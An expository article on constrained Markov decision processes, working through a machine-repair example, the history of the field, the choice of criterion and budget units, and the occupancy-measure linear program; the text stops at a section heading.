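# Constrained Markov decision processes: linear programs, duality and randomized policies

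## What a constrained Markov decision process is

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models a sequence of choices under uncertainty, in which a decision-maker maximizes expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs within fixed budgets. It extends the standard Markov decision process (MDP), which has no budgets. Operations researchers developed the theory of MDPs from the 1950s and began to add constraints in the 1960s, for problems involving inventories, worn equipment and, later, communication networks. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, have since adopted CMDPs to state safety requirements.

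### States, actions and rewards

Feinberg and Shwartz, in the *Introduction* to their *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, transition probabilities and a reward function. At each time step, the decision-maker sees the current state s, takes an available action a and receives the reward r(s,a). The system then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

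One of the smallest examples with a decision to make is a machine that is either Working or in Repair. In Working, the operator can run it "fast", which earns 3 and breaks the machine with probability 1/2, or "slow", which earns 1 and never breaks it. A broken machine spends the next step in Repair, where the only action earns 0, costs 1 and returns the machine to Working. The machine starts in Working.

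The process has no last step, so the sum of rewards could grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. We can interpret γ as a survival probability, because if the process stops for good with probability 1−γ after each step, then γ^t is the probability that step t happens. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) traces this interpretation to earlier work. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1−γ makes the weights add up to one, so the result is a weighted average reward per step.

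On that scale running slow for ever is worth exactly 1. Running fast for ever takes a little algebra. Write V for its discounted reward before normalization, starting in Working. The operator earns 3 at once; with probability 1/2 the machine is Working again at the next step, and with probability 1/2 it is Working again one step after that. So

V = 3 + ½γV + ½γ²V,

which gives (1−γ)V = 6/(2+γ). With γ = 0.9 that is about 2.07. The same kind of recursion for the repair cost gives γ/(2+γ), or about 0.31, which means that the machine spends 31% of its discounted time in Repair. If nobody minds the repairs, fast is plainly the better choice.

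### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Classes of policy differ in what the rule may take into account.

| Class of policy | What the action may depend on | Example for the machine |
|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | everything that has happened so far | fast until the second breakdown, slow from then on |
| Markov | the current state and the time | fast for the first ten steps, slow afterwards |
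| Stationary | the current state alone, possibly with a random draw at each step | in Working, fast with probability 0.4 every time |
| Deterministic | the current state alone, with one certain action in each state | always fast |
| Mixture | one random draw before the start, then the policy drawn | toss a coin once: heads always fast, tails always slow |

Every deterministic policy is stationary, every stationary policy is Markov, and every Markov policy is history-dependent. Mixtures are outside this nesting. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that authors disagree on whether "stationary" allows randomization. In their own definitions it does not, and they write "randomized stationary" for what the table calls stationary.

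In the mixture, the coin is tossed before the process begins and the operator then sticks to the result. Strauch and Veinott (1966) showed in *A property of sequential control processes* that this adds nothing new, because some ordinary history-dependent rule produces exactly the same probabilities. For the coin-tossing operator, the rule is to run fast with probability 1/2 at the first step and repeat that first action at every later step.

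That rule still needs a memory. The operator can match its expected rewards and costs without one, because each term of the discounted sum depends only on the probability of each state-action pair at that time. A result that Piunovskiy and Zhang call the Derman–Strauch lemma says that for every policy, some Markov policy gives every state-action pair the same probability at every time. At each time and state, the Markov policy chooses each action with its conditional probability under the original policy. For the coin-tossing operator, this means running the machine fast with probability 1/2 at the start. At the next step, an always-fast machine is Working with probability 1/2 and an always-slow one is certain to be Working, so a machine found Working is always-fast with probability 1/3, and the Markov policy runs it fast with that probability. At the step after that, the probability is 3/7.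 The individual histories differ from those of the coin-tosser, whose machine never changes speed, but every expected reward and cost is the same.

With finitely many states and a discount factor, the policy need not depend on time. For γ = 0.9, the stationary policy that runs fast with probability 20/49, about 0.41, has the same discounted reward and discounted repair cost as the coin toss.

### Adding the budgets

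A CMDP keeps the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP and adds cost functions c_1, …, c_n and budgets d_1, …, d_n. The problem is to choose a policy that solves

maximize (1−γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ]

subject to (1−γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t c_i(s_t,a_t) ] ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, n,

where s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and E is the expectation over the random transitions and any random choices of the policy. The maximum runs over all policies, including those that use the whole history. A policy is feasible if it meets every budget, and a feasible policy is optimal if no other feasible policy earns more. Discounting is one of several ways to add up reward and cost over time, and the choice among them affects what a budget means.

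Other texts write the same problem with different signs and scales. For example, Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* maximizes the discounted sum of one reward function and requires the discounted sum of each other reward function to be at least a threshold θ_i. Since a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, and those sums lack the factor (1−γ), the corresponding budget is d_i = −(1−γ)θ_i. Omitting this factor when converting between the conventions makes the budget wrong by a factor of ten at γ = 0.9.

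The machine has one cost, which is 1 for each step in Repair, and one budget d on the normalized sum of that cost. If d is at least γ/(2+γ), the budget has no effect and always running fast remains optimal. If d = 0, the operator can never run fast, because any positive probability of doing so makes the expected repair cost positive. Between these values, always running fast exceeds the budget and always running slow uses none of it.

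The budget d limits the expected amount of repair, so an unlucky run can exceed it if other runs use less. This is also why dynamic programming, the usual method for MDPs, fails. It works backwards, finding the best continuation from each state regardless of what happened before, and builds the policy from these continuations. Under a budget on an expectation, the best continuation from Working depends on how much repair the rest of the plan uses, including in branches that did not occur. Feinberg and Shwartz say that dynamic programming usually cannot solve constrained problems directly, and that linear and convex programming are the more natural tools.

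### Why use a budget and not a penalty

Instead of imposing a constraint, the operator could subtract a penalty from the reward for each step in Repair and solve an ordinary MDP, but a suitable penalty can be hard to choose. Take the machine with γ = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, always fast scores about 1.14 against 1 for always slow, and the machine spends 31% of its discounted time in Repair. With a penalty of 4, always fast scores about 0.83, so always slow is the best policy and the machine never breaks. At a single penalty between 3 and 4, the two speeds tie, along with every way of alternating between them. No penalty therefore singles out a policy for an operator who can tolerate repairs a tenth of the time.

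A budget also spares the decision-maker from weighing two quantities that may have no good exchange rate. Communication networks are the classic example. Lazar (1983), in *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium*, studied models of packet networks in which a heavier load raises both the average throughput (the rate at which the network delivers packets) and the average delay. To use a penalty, an engineer would have to decide how many packets per second a millisecond of delay is worth. Setting a limit on average delay is much easier. Lazar therefore maximized throughput subject to such a limit. The solution was a "window", which lets the source send freely until a certain number of packets is in transit and then makes it wait. *On the modeling and optimal flow control of the Jacksonian network* reports the same form of solution for a network fed through a controller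 node, with a window size that depends on the offered load and on the service rates of the controller and the network.

Little's law, a standard fact of queueing theory, lets us write a limit on average delay as a constraint on a long-run average cost. In the long run, the average number of packets in the network equals throughput times average delay. An average delay of at most τ therefore means that the average number of packets minus τ times the throughput is at most zero. This difference is a single long-run average cost with a budget of 0.

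Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds, roughly, that a single reward signal can express any goal, which would make several objectives unnecessary. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári contrasts CMDPs with this view, arguing that the problems people want to solve are usually easiest to specify with more than one objective. One of his examples is an autonomous car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort. How far the right penalty can replace a constraint is a mathematical question, and the machine example already suggests that the answer is not simple. But if each repair comes with an invoice, the penalty is known and a budget on repairs would be artificial. A budget makes most sense when the limit comes from outside, such as from a contract, a regulator or the patience of the people waiting.

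### Origins, 1960 to 1999

A change of unknowns later made constraints easy to handle. In *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*, a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale, Manne took as unknowns the joint probabilities x_ij that the system is in state i and the decision is j, rather than the decision to make in each state. Average reward is a linear function of these probabilities, and the conditions that tie them to the transition probabilities are also linear. Finding the best policy thus becomes a linear program, the maximization of a linear function under linear equations and inequalities. The journal version, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions* (1960), applied the idea to an inventory problem. In its abstract, Manne was cautious about whether the method would compute faster than dynamic programming, and valued the link between the two fields for its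 own sake.

In the same year F. d'Epenoux published a linear program for the discounted case in French, which Piunovskiy and Zhang think was perhaps the first. An English version, *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, followed in 1963. *On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a short note in the same issue as Manne's article, used the properties of linear programs to prove that Manne's problem, which had no budgets, has an optimal solution that needs no randomization.

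Cyrus Derman and his co-authors added budgets to the model. A limit on an expected cost is one more linear inequality in Manne's unknowns, so the linear program barely changes. Derman and Klein's *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models* (1965) pointed out that, for problems with a finite horizon, linear programming can handle large numbers of side constraints that would be hard to treat by dynamic programming. Derman's 1970 book on finite-state decision processes gave a chapter to constrained problems. Derman and Veinott treated long-run average cost in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972). Earlier solutions had assumed that, under every deterministic policy, the system ends up in the same group of recurring states wherever it starts. Derman and Veinott removed that assumption with Dantzig–Wolfe decomposition, which splits a large linear program into small ones and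 a master program that combines their solutions.

Derman had also complained in his book that nobody had treated the linear program properly for MDPs with several such groups. Arie Hordijk and his doctoral student Lodewijk Kallenberg, at Leiden from 1976, took up this problem. In 1979 they showed how to read an optimal deterministic policy off the linear program for the general unconstrained problem. They also found that, with constraints, the general case may have no optimal stationary policy, although some Markov policy is always optimal. Kallenberg's 1983 monograph collected the theory for finite MDPs, and Piunovskiy and Zhang still call it authoritative.

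The modern form of the "convex analytic" approach is credited to Vivek Borkar, for a 1988 paper and a 1991 book. The approach works with the set of all occupancy measures. An occupancy measure gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair, which Manne wrote as x_ij. The set is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure. Reward and costs are linear functions of the occupancy measure, so a constrained Markov decision process becomes a convex optimization problem even when there are infinitely many states and no finite linear program exists.

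By the 1990s, the results were scattered across different criteria and assumptions about the state space. Eitan Altman worked through them in a series of papers, including *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) and *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1996), and then brought the theory together in his book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). The first part covers finite models. It describes which occupancy measures policies can achieve, reduces the control problem to a linear program, and derives the dual program, with Lagrange multipliers as weights on the constraints. A chapter on flow and service control in a single-server queue applies this to the kind of trade-off that Lazar had studied. The second part extends the results to infinite state and action spaces. The third examines how optimal values and policies change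 with the time horizon or discount factor, and how finite linear programs can approximate an infinite problem.

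## Choosing the criterion and the budget

Discounting is one of four common rules for adding up reward and cost over time. Each rule applies in the same way to the reward and to every cost, and each has its own solution method. In the table, H is a fixed number of steps and T is the random step at which the process reaches an end state.

| Criterion | Cost that must stay within the budget | Typical task |
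|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon | E[ Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} c(s_t,a_t) ] | a work shift, a course of treatment |
| Discounted | (1−γ) E[ Σ_{t=0}^{∞} γ^t c(s_t,a_t) ] | a process that an outside event may stop at any step |
| Total until an end state | E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} c(s_t,a_t) ] | a delivery trip, which ends on arrival |
| Long-run average | lim_{N→∞} (1/N) E[ Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} c(s_t,a_t) ] | a packet network that runs day and night |

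### What each criterion leaves out

A finite horizon leaves out everything after step H. Suppose the machine's operator has a shift of ten steps and a repair budget of 0. The best plan is to run slow for nine steps and fast at the tenth, for a total of 12. The machine breaks at the end half the time, but the repair falls into the next shift and doesn't count against this operator's budget. The best action depends on how much time remains, so Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, let a policy use a different rule at every step. To remove the end effect, the modeller has to add a cost that depends on the machine's state at the end of the shift.

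Discounting weights a cost that arrives k steps after the action that caused it by γ^k, relative to an immediate cost. With γ = 0.9, damage that appears after 50 steps counts for about half a percent of its size. This is correct if the process stops with probability 0.1 after each step, since few runs last long enough to suffer the damage. If the process continues, the damage occurs but barely affects the criterion.

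A total taken until an end state ignores timing, so a ten-minute trip and a ten-hour trip with the same fuel bill count as equally good unless time is one of the costs. The process must also end, because if the operator could collect 1 per slow step and postpone the end forever, the total reward would be infinite. Dufour and Piunovskiy study constrained problems in which the reward and all costs are totals of this kind over an infinite horizon. A discounted problem is the special case in which the process ends with probability 1−γ after every step, whatever the operator does. With γ = 0.8, the machine lasts five steps on average, and a normalized repair budget of 1/7 allows an average of 5/7 of a step in Repair over its lifetime.

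Costs over any finite stretch of time, however long, don't affect the long-run average. An operator who runs fast for a million steps and slow from then on has an average repair cost of 0. The limit may not exist if a policy keeps changing how it chooses actions, so Agnihotri's doctoral dissertation, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025), uses the upper limit, the highest level the running average keeps returning to. For a stationary policy in a finite model, the limit always exists, though it can depend on the starting state, as *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) points out.

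### Converting a budget to the right units

Without the factor 1−γ, a cost of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 5 when γ = 0.8 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Multiplying a budget D on this total by 1−γ gives d = (1−γ)D, which is on the same per-step scale as a long-run average.

Converting the raw budget to an average cost per step matters most when γ changes. A raw budget of 5 allows an average cost of 0.5 per step at γ = 0.9 but only 0.05 at γ = 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 while tuning a program, without changing the raw budget, therefore makes the limit ten times as strict.

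*Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses the same normalization and applies one discount factor to the objective and every constraint, so a single occupancy measure serves for all of them. Sharing a discount factor can be a poor assumption, because interest rates may justify discounting next year's profit, but an injury next year is as bad as one today.

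Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, note that many tasks in safe reinforcement learning set the limit as an undiscounted sum over an episode, a run of fixed length, while the theory works with discounted sums. They require the limit and the cost to be on the same scale. For example, a limit of 25 over an episode of 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step. If the cost is spread evenly, the matching raw discounted budget at γ = 0.99 is 0.025/0.01 = 2.5, so using 25 as the discounted budget would permit ten times the intended cost.

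If the cost is not spread evenly, 2.5 is only a guess. For non-negative costs, there is a guaranteed conversion. Every discount weight in an episode of H steps is at least γ^(H−1), so a raw discounted budget of γ^(H−1)·D keeps the episode's undiscounted cost within D. For 1,000 steps, the factor γ^(H−1) is about 0.90 at γ = 0.9999, which gives a modest safety margin, but about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99, which makes the budget too small to be useful. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) replaces the cumulative cost of a treatment with a discounted sum. It also recommends a modest horizon and a γ close to 1, and describes its argument as heuristic.

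### A discounted budget does not enforce the same average

Even in the right units, a discounted budget and an average budget are different constraints. Let γ = 0.8, let the normalized repair budget be 1/7, and let the operator run fast with probability p whenever the machine is Working. Write q for the discounted share of time in Repair, so that 1−q is the share in Working. The machine enters Repair only by breaking one step earlier, which happens with probability p/2 per Working step. Hence

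q = γ · (p/2) · (1−q), which gives q = γp/(2+γp).

The factor γ appears because each repair comes one step after the fast run that caused it. Reward rises with p, so the operator uses the whole budget. Setting q = 1/7 gives p = 5/12 and a normalized reward of 11/7, about 1.57.

Now leave the machine running under this policy. In the long run the factor γ drops out of the equation, and the share of time in Repair is

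p/(2+p) = 5/29 ≈ 0.172,

against a budget of 1/7 ≈ 0.143. The policy is optimal for the discounted problem and exceeds the same budget in the long run by a fifth.

The difference arises because the machine starts in Working, so it cannot be in Repair at the first step. The probability of Repair is 0.208, 0.165 and 0.174 at the next three steps, and it then settles at 0.172. Discounting gives the first step 20% of the total weight, while the long-run average gives it none.

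For this budget and any γ of at least 1/3, the optimal discounted policy has a long-run repair share of 1/(1+6γ), which is 0.156 at γ = 0.9 and 0.144 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1/3 the share is 1/3, because the discounted budget then allows the operator to run fast all the time. The gap closes as γ approaches 1, and not only in this example. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo state that the normalized discounted value of a fixed policy tends to its long-run average if every policy keeps visiting every state. *Robustness of Convex Optimization with Application to Controled Markov Chains* extends the convergence to the optimal values and policies of constrained problems.

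The convergence result in *Robustness of Convex Optimization with Application to Controled Markov Chains* suggests taking γ close to 1, but Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, doubt that this is enough. They argue that using a discounted cost as a stand-in for safety steers training towards policies that are safe only in the short term. Their algorithm trains neural-network policies directly on average reward and average cost. They compared it on simulated robots and two larger control tasks with discounted methods such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), run at γ = 0.999, and scored every method on average reward. On a task in which an ant-like robot gathers objects, their algorithm earned 41.1% more reward than CPO and met the cost limit. On the two larger tasks it broke the limit more often, though it still did better than the other methods.

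These experiments do not isolate the effect of the criterion, because the new method also estimates its quantities differently and recovers differently after a violation. For a system that settles as quickly as the machine, the mismatch at γ = 0.999 is below a tenth of a percent, so much of the gain may come from the algorithm. But a γ near 1 weakens the performance guarantee behind CPO, which contains factors of 1/(1−γ) and becomes vacuous as γ approaches 1.

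In *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) cite Agnihotri and his co-authors for the warning that a bound on discounted cost need not enforce the bound on average cost. They add that the average criterion does not require the modeller to choose a horizon or a discount factor. One of their examples is a wireless transmitter that minimizes average power under a limit on average delay.

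### Expected cost and single runs

Because all four criteria limit an expectation, a policy can meet the budget while many of its runs do not. Under the discounted policy with p = 5/12, a machine that breaks at the first step spends the next one in Repair. That step alone has a weight of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is more than the limit of 1/7. This happens in 5/24 of runs, or about 21%, and later breakdowns push other runs over the limit.

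Under the long-run average criterion, random variation within a run averages out. If the operator runs fast with probability 1/3 at every Working step, the machine spends 1/7 of its time in Repair in practically every run. A mixture policy can have the same expected cost but vary much more between runs. Suppose the operator draws once before the start, choosing "always fast" with probability 3/7 and "always slow" otherwise. Under "always fast", the machine spends a third of its time in Repair, so the expected share is again 1/7, and the expected average reward is 10/7 under both policies. But in three runs out of seven, the machine is in Repair more than twice as often as the budget allows.

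A sample-path constraint rules this mixture out because it requires the average cost of the run itself to stay within the limit with probability one. *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* finds that expected and sample-path limits are equivalent for certain classes of MDP but lead to different feasible and optimal policies for many others. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives a further reason to prefer sample-path limits in models where a policy can create several separate sets of recurrent states. In these models, the only optimal policy under an expected limit can violate Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule on which dynamic programming rests, and sample-path limits avoid this problem.

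Some limits must hold in every run and at every step. If costs are non-negative, a budget of 0 achieves this, since a non-negative quantity with expectation zero is zero with probability one. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this fact to turn a ban on unsafe states into an ordinary CMDP. It criticizes positive budgets for confusing the problem statement with an algorithm setting. That criticism is fair when unsafe states must never occur, but an operator who can tolerate some repairs has a real positive limit. A zero budget also forces the machine to run slow forever, which reduces the reward to 1 from the 1.57 possible with a budget of 1/7. If running slow broke the machine even once in a thousand steps, no policy could meet a zero budget.

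### Picking a criterion and testing the budget

The choice of criterion depends first on how the process ends. A finite horizon suits a process that ends on a fixed date. Total cost suits one that ends through the actions themselves, such as a trip. Discounting suits a process that an outside event may stop at a roughly constant rate, with γ equal to the probability of continuing for another step. The long-run average suits a process with no foreseeable end, unless its early phase matters too much to ignore. The wording of the limit is often a good guide, because a contract limit stated "per trip" or "per month" specifies the period.

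Agnihotri observes that most methods for constrained reinforcement learning assume discounting, so the available software may support only that. In that case one should solve the discounted problem, compute the resulting policy's cost under the criterion that matters, and tighten the budget if necessary. For the machine with γ = 0.8, a discounted budget of 2/17, about 0.118, produces the policy with a long-run repair share of exactly 1/7.

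Before any of this, it is worth minimizing the cost alone, ignoring the reward, to check that the budget is attainable. This is an ordinary MDP without constraints. If the minimum is above the budget, no policy is feasible. If it equals the budget, feasible policies exist but none has slack, so results that rely on Slater's condition (some policy meets every budget with slack) do not apply. The test must use the true starting state. For example, if a machine starts in Repair with γ = 0.8, the first step alone adds 0.2 to the discounted cost, so no policy can meet a discounted budget of 1/7.

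It also helps to compute the cost of the policy that is best without a budget, because a budget above that cost has no effect. For the machine, this cost is 1/3 under the long-run average criterion and 2/7 (about 0.286) under the discounted criterion with γ = 0.8. With a budget of 0.3, the operator can therefore run fast for ever in the discounted problem but not in the average problem.

Several budgets must be tested together, because each can be attainable on its own when no policy meets them all. Suppose the operator must keep the long-run share of Repair within 1/7 and, to satisfy customers, the share of slow running within 1/7 as well. Each budget is attainable on its own, since always running slow gives zero repairs and always running fast gives zero slow running. But a repair share of q comes with a fast share of 2q and leaves 1−3q for slow running, which is at least 4/7 when q is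 at most 1/7. To test the budgets jointly, find the smallest number z for which some policy keeps every cost c_i within d_i + z. The budgets are attainable together exactly when z is at most zero. Here z is 3/28, and the operator comes closest to meeting both limits by running fast two times out of three, which puts a quarter of the time in Repair and a quarter in slow running.

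## Solving a discounted problem as a linear program

In the machine example, it was easy to test two budgets together because the shares of time spent running fast, running slow and in repair determine every expected reward and cost. Manne replaced action probabilities with shares of this kind as the unknowns. This works for any discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, and standard software can solve the resulting linear program.

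The change of unknowns helps because reward is a complicated function of the action probabilities but a linear function of the shares. With γ = 0.8, a machine that runs fast with probability p earns (2+4p)/(2+0.8p), which is not linear in p. With many states, the formula is a ratio of polynomials in all the action probabilities. In terms of the shares, the machine's reward is 3 times the share of fast running plus the share of slow running.

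### The occupancy measure

Let μ(s) be the probability that the process starts in state s. The normalized occupancy measure of a policy gives each state-action pair the number

x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σ_{t=0}^{∞} γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The numbers x(s,a) are non-negative and add up to one. If the process stops with probability 1−γ after each step, x(s,a) is the probability that the last step takes action a in state s.

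Every expected discounted sum is a linear function of x. The expected reward at step t is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Hence

(1−γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ] = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Σ_{s,a} P(s_t = s, a_t = a) r(s,a) = Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a).

The last step swaps the two sums, which is valid because there are finitely many pairs and the discount weights have a finite sum. The same calculation works for each cost c_i, with the same x. A cost with a different discount factor would need its own occupancy measure, which makes the problem much harder.

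### The flow constraints

Some lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one are not the occupancy measure of any policy. For example, the machine cannot spend half its time in Repair, because each repair must follow a breakdown.

To find the exact conditions, write x(s) = Σ_a x(s,a) for the share of time in state s, and split off the first step:

x(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + (1−γ) Σ_{t=0}^{∞} γ^{t+1} P(s_{t+1} = s).

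The process can be in s at step t+1 only by arriving from some pair (s′,a′) at step t, so

P(s_{t+1} = s) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s_t = s′, a_t = a′) P(s|s′,a′).

Substituting this and collecting the discounted probabilities gives one equation for each state:

Σ_a x(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′).

These are the flow constraints. The left side is the time the process spends in s, and the right side is what enters s, either at the start or by a transition from another pair. The derivation does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so the equations hold even for a policy that uses the whole history.

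Adding the equations over all states gives Σx = (1−γ) + γΣx, so Σx = 1 and a separate constraint on the total would be redundant.

### From an occupancy measure back to a policy

The converse is also true: any non-negative x that satisfies the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy. The policy is

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / x(s)

wherever x(s) is positive, with any action probabilities at all where x(s) is zero.

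To prove it, let P_π(s|s′) be the probability of moving from s′ to s in one step under π. Since x(s′,a′) = x(s′)π(a′|s′) for every pair, the flow constraints become

x(s) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} x(s′) P_π(s|s′).

The true state shares of π also satisfy this equation, because every policy satisfies the flow constraints, so we only need to show that the equation has one solution. Suppose it had two, and let D(s) be their difference. The starting terms cancel, leaving D(s) = γ Σ_{s′} D(s′)P_π(s|s′). Because the transition probabilities from each s′ sum to one, taking absolute values and summing over s gives Σ|D(s)| ≤ γ Σ|D(s)|. Since γ is less than 1, D must be zero everywhere. Szepesvári's proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* reaches the same conclusion by inverting the matrix I − γP_π.

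The state shares of π are therefore x(s). Multiplying them by π(a|s) gives back x(s,a), which completes the proof.

It follows that stationary policies suffice. Take any policy, with as much memory as you like, and compute its occupancy measure. Some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, and so the same expected reward and the same expected costs. This is where the probability 20/49 for the coin-tossing operator with γ = 0.9 comes from. Always fast gives shares of 20/29 for fast running and 9/29 for repair, and always slow gives a share of 1 for slow running. The average of the two has 10/29 for fast and 1/2 for slow, and

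(10/29) / (10/29 + 1/2) = 20/49.

The average of two occupancy measures is easy to take, whereas averaging the two policies' action probabilities would have given 1/2, which is wrong.

### The linear program

We can now replace the maximization over all policies by

maximize Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to

Σ_a x(s,a) − γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′) = (1−γ) μ(s) for every state s,

Σ_{s,a} c_i(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d_i for i = 1, …, n,

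x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every available pair (s,a).

Every policy corresponds to a nonnegative x that satisfies the flow constraints, and every such x comes from a policy, so the linear program has the same optimal value as the original problem. These constraints confine x to a closed and bounded set, so an optimal policy exists if any policy meets the budgets. The dual program's variables include a multiplier for each budget.

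Texts differ in how they scale x. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) omits the factor 1−γ, so the right-hand side of the flow constraints is the starting distribution and the variables sum to 1/(1−γ). If the budgets are scaled the same way, the recovered policy is unchanged because the factor cancels in the ratio.

The unnormalized form can also be safer numerically. Many solvers accept errors of about 10⁻⁶ in each constraint by default. With γ = 0.999 and a uniform starting distribution over 10,000 states, each normalized right-hand side is only 10⁻⁷, so a solver could ignore the starting distribution and still report success.

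Tiny values also cause trouble in policy recovery. If a solver returns x(s,a) = 10⁻¹² for one action in a state and 3 × 10⁻¹² for another, the ratio between them is just rounding error, so it is better to treat the state as one the policy never visits.

The theory allows any action in these states. Tercan and Ozay call them unreachable, but that is true only for the given starting distribution and the recovered policy. Another policy might well reach them, and a real system can also end up there if the model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. The policy formula does not specify an action in these states, so it is sensible to choose one deliberately, for example the action with the lowest expected cost from that state.

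### Solving the machine

The machine has three state-action pairs, with occupancies x(fast), x(slow) and x(repair). With γ = 0.8, a start in Working and a repair budget of 1/7, the program is

maximize 3x(fast) + x(slow)

subject to

x(fast) + x(slow) = 0.2 + 0.8 [ ½x(fast) + x(slow) + x(repair) ] (Working)

x(repair) = 0.8 · ½x(fast) (Repair)

x(repair) ≤ 1/7 (budget)

with all three variables non-negative.

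It is small enough to solve by hand. The Repair equation says that x(repair) = 0.4x(fast). Since the three shares add up to one, x(slow) = 1 − 1.4x(fast). Substituting this in the objective leaves 1 + 1.6x(fast), so the operator wants as much fast running as the budget permits. The budget requires 0.4x(fast) ≤ 1/7, which gives

x(fast) = 5/14, x(slow) = 1/2, x(repair) = 1/7,

and a reward of 15/14 + 7/14 = 11/7. The probability of running fast in Working is (5/14)/(5/14 + 7/14) = 5/12, which agrees with the direct calculation of the discounted policy from its repair share.

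To check the solution, go through the flows into Working one at a time.

| Flow into Working | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the process | 0.2 × 1 | 7/35 |
| After a fast step without a breakdown | 0.8 × 1/2 × 5/14 | 5/35 |
| After a slow step | 0.8 × 1 × 1/2 | 14/35 |
| After a repair | 0.8 × 1 × 1/7 | 4/35 |
| Total | | 30/35 = 6/7 |

The time in Working is 5/14 + 1/2 = 6/7, as required. Breakdowns are the only flow into Repair, and that flow is 0.8 × 1/2 × 5/14 = 1/7, which equals x(repair). The three shares add up to 5/14 + 7/14 + 2/14 = 1, and the repair share uses the budget exactly.

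A second check uses the policy and ignores the program. In Working, the operator earns 1 + 2 × 5/12 = 11/6 on average and breaks the machine with probability 5/24. The unnormalized value V of starting in Working therefore satisfies

V = 11/6 + 0.8 (19/24) V + 0.64 (5/24) V,

so V = 55/7, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 11/7 again. This kind of check is worth doing for larger problems too, because it catches mistakes in the coefficients that a solver cannot detect.

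Mixing the two scales is one such mistake. Suppose the starting term is 1 instead of 0.2, while the budget stays at 1/7. The solver then returns x(fast) = 5/14, x(slow) = 9/2 and x(repair) = 1/7. This solution looks plausible and meets the budget, but the shares add up to 5 instead of 1. The operator would run the machine fast with probability 5/68, or about 7%, instead of 42%. The normalized reward falls from 1.57 to 1.11, and the machine uses only a fifth of the repair time the budget allows.

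The points that satisfy the flow constraints form a line segment, with the always-slow policy at one end and the always-fast policy at the other. The budget cuts this segment between its ends, and the best remaining point is at the cut, so the optimal policy randomizes.

### A fixed number of steps

When the process lasts exactly H steps, the best action depends on the time, so one share per state-action pair is not enough. The variables become x_t(s,a) = P(s_t = s, a_t = a), one set for each step from t = 0 to H−1. There is no discounting, and the variables for each step add up to one. The program is

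maximize Σ_t Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) x_t(s,a)

subject to

Σ_a x_0(s,a) = μ(s) for every s,

Σ_a x_t(s,a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) x_{t−1}(s′,a′) for every s and t = 1, …, H−1,

Σ_t Σ_{s,a} c_i(s,a) x_t(s,a) ≤ D_i for every i,

and x_t(s,a) ≥ 0, where D_i is the budget on the total cost. The policy at step t chooses action a in state s with probability x_t(s,a)/Σ_b x_t(s,b). Rewards, costs and transition probabilities may themselves change with t, which only changes the coefficients.

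Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2020), in *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints*, give the same program for minimizing a cost. They say that a unique policy generates each occupancy measure. However, policies that generate the same measure can choose differently in states they cannot reach at a given step, and there may be many such states in the early steps.

A machine has a three-step shift, starts in Working and must spend an expected total of at most 1/4 of a step in Repair. Its linear program has nine variables, six flow equations and one budget constraint. As in the ten-step shift, the last step should be fast. If the operator runs fast at the first and second steps with probabilities f₀ and f₁, the flow equations reduce the expected reward to 5 + 1.5f₀ + 0.5f₁ and the budget constraint to ½f₀ + ½f₁ ≤ 1/4. Running fast at the first step earns more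 per unit of repair, because a breakdown then replaces only a slow step with repair, whereas a breakdown at the second step replaces the fast last step. The optimal plan is therefore to run fast with probability 1/2 at the first step, slow at the second and fast at the third, which earns 5.75.

### When no policy is feasible

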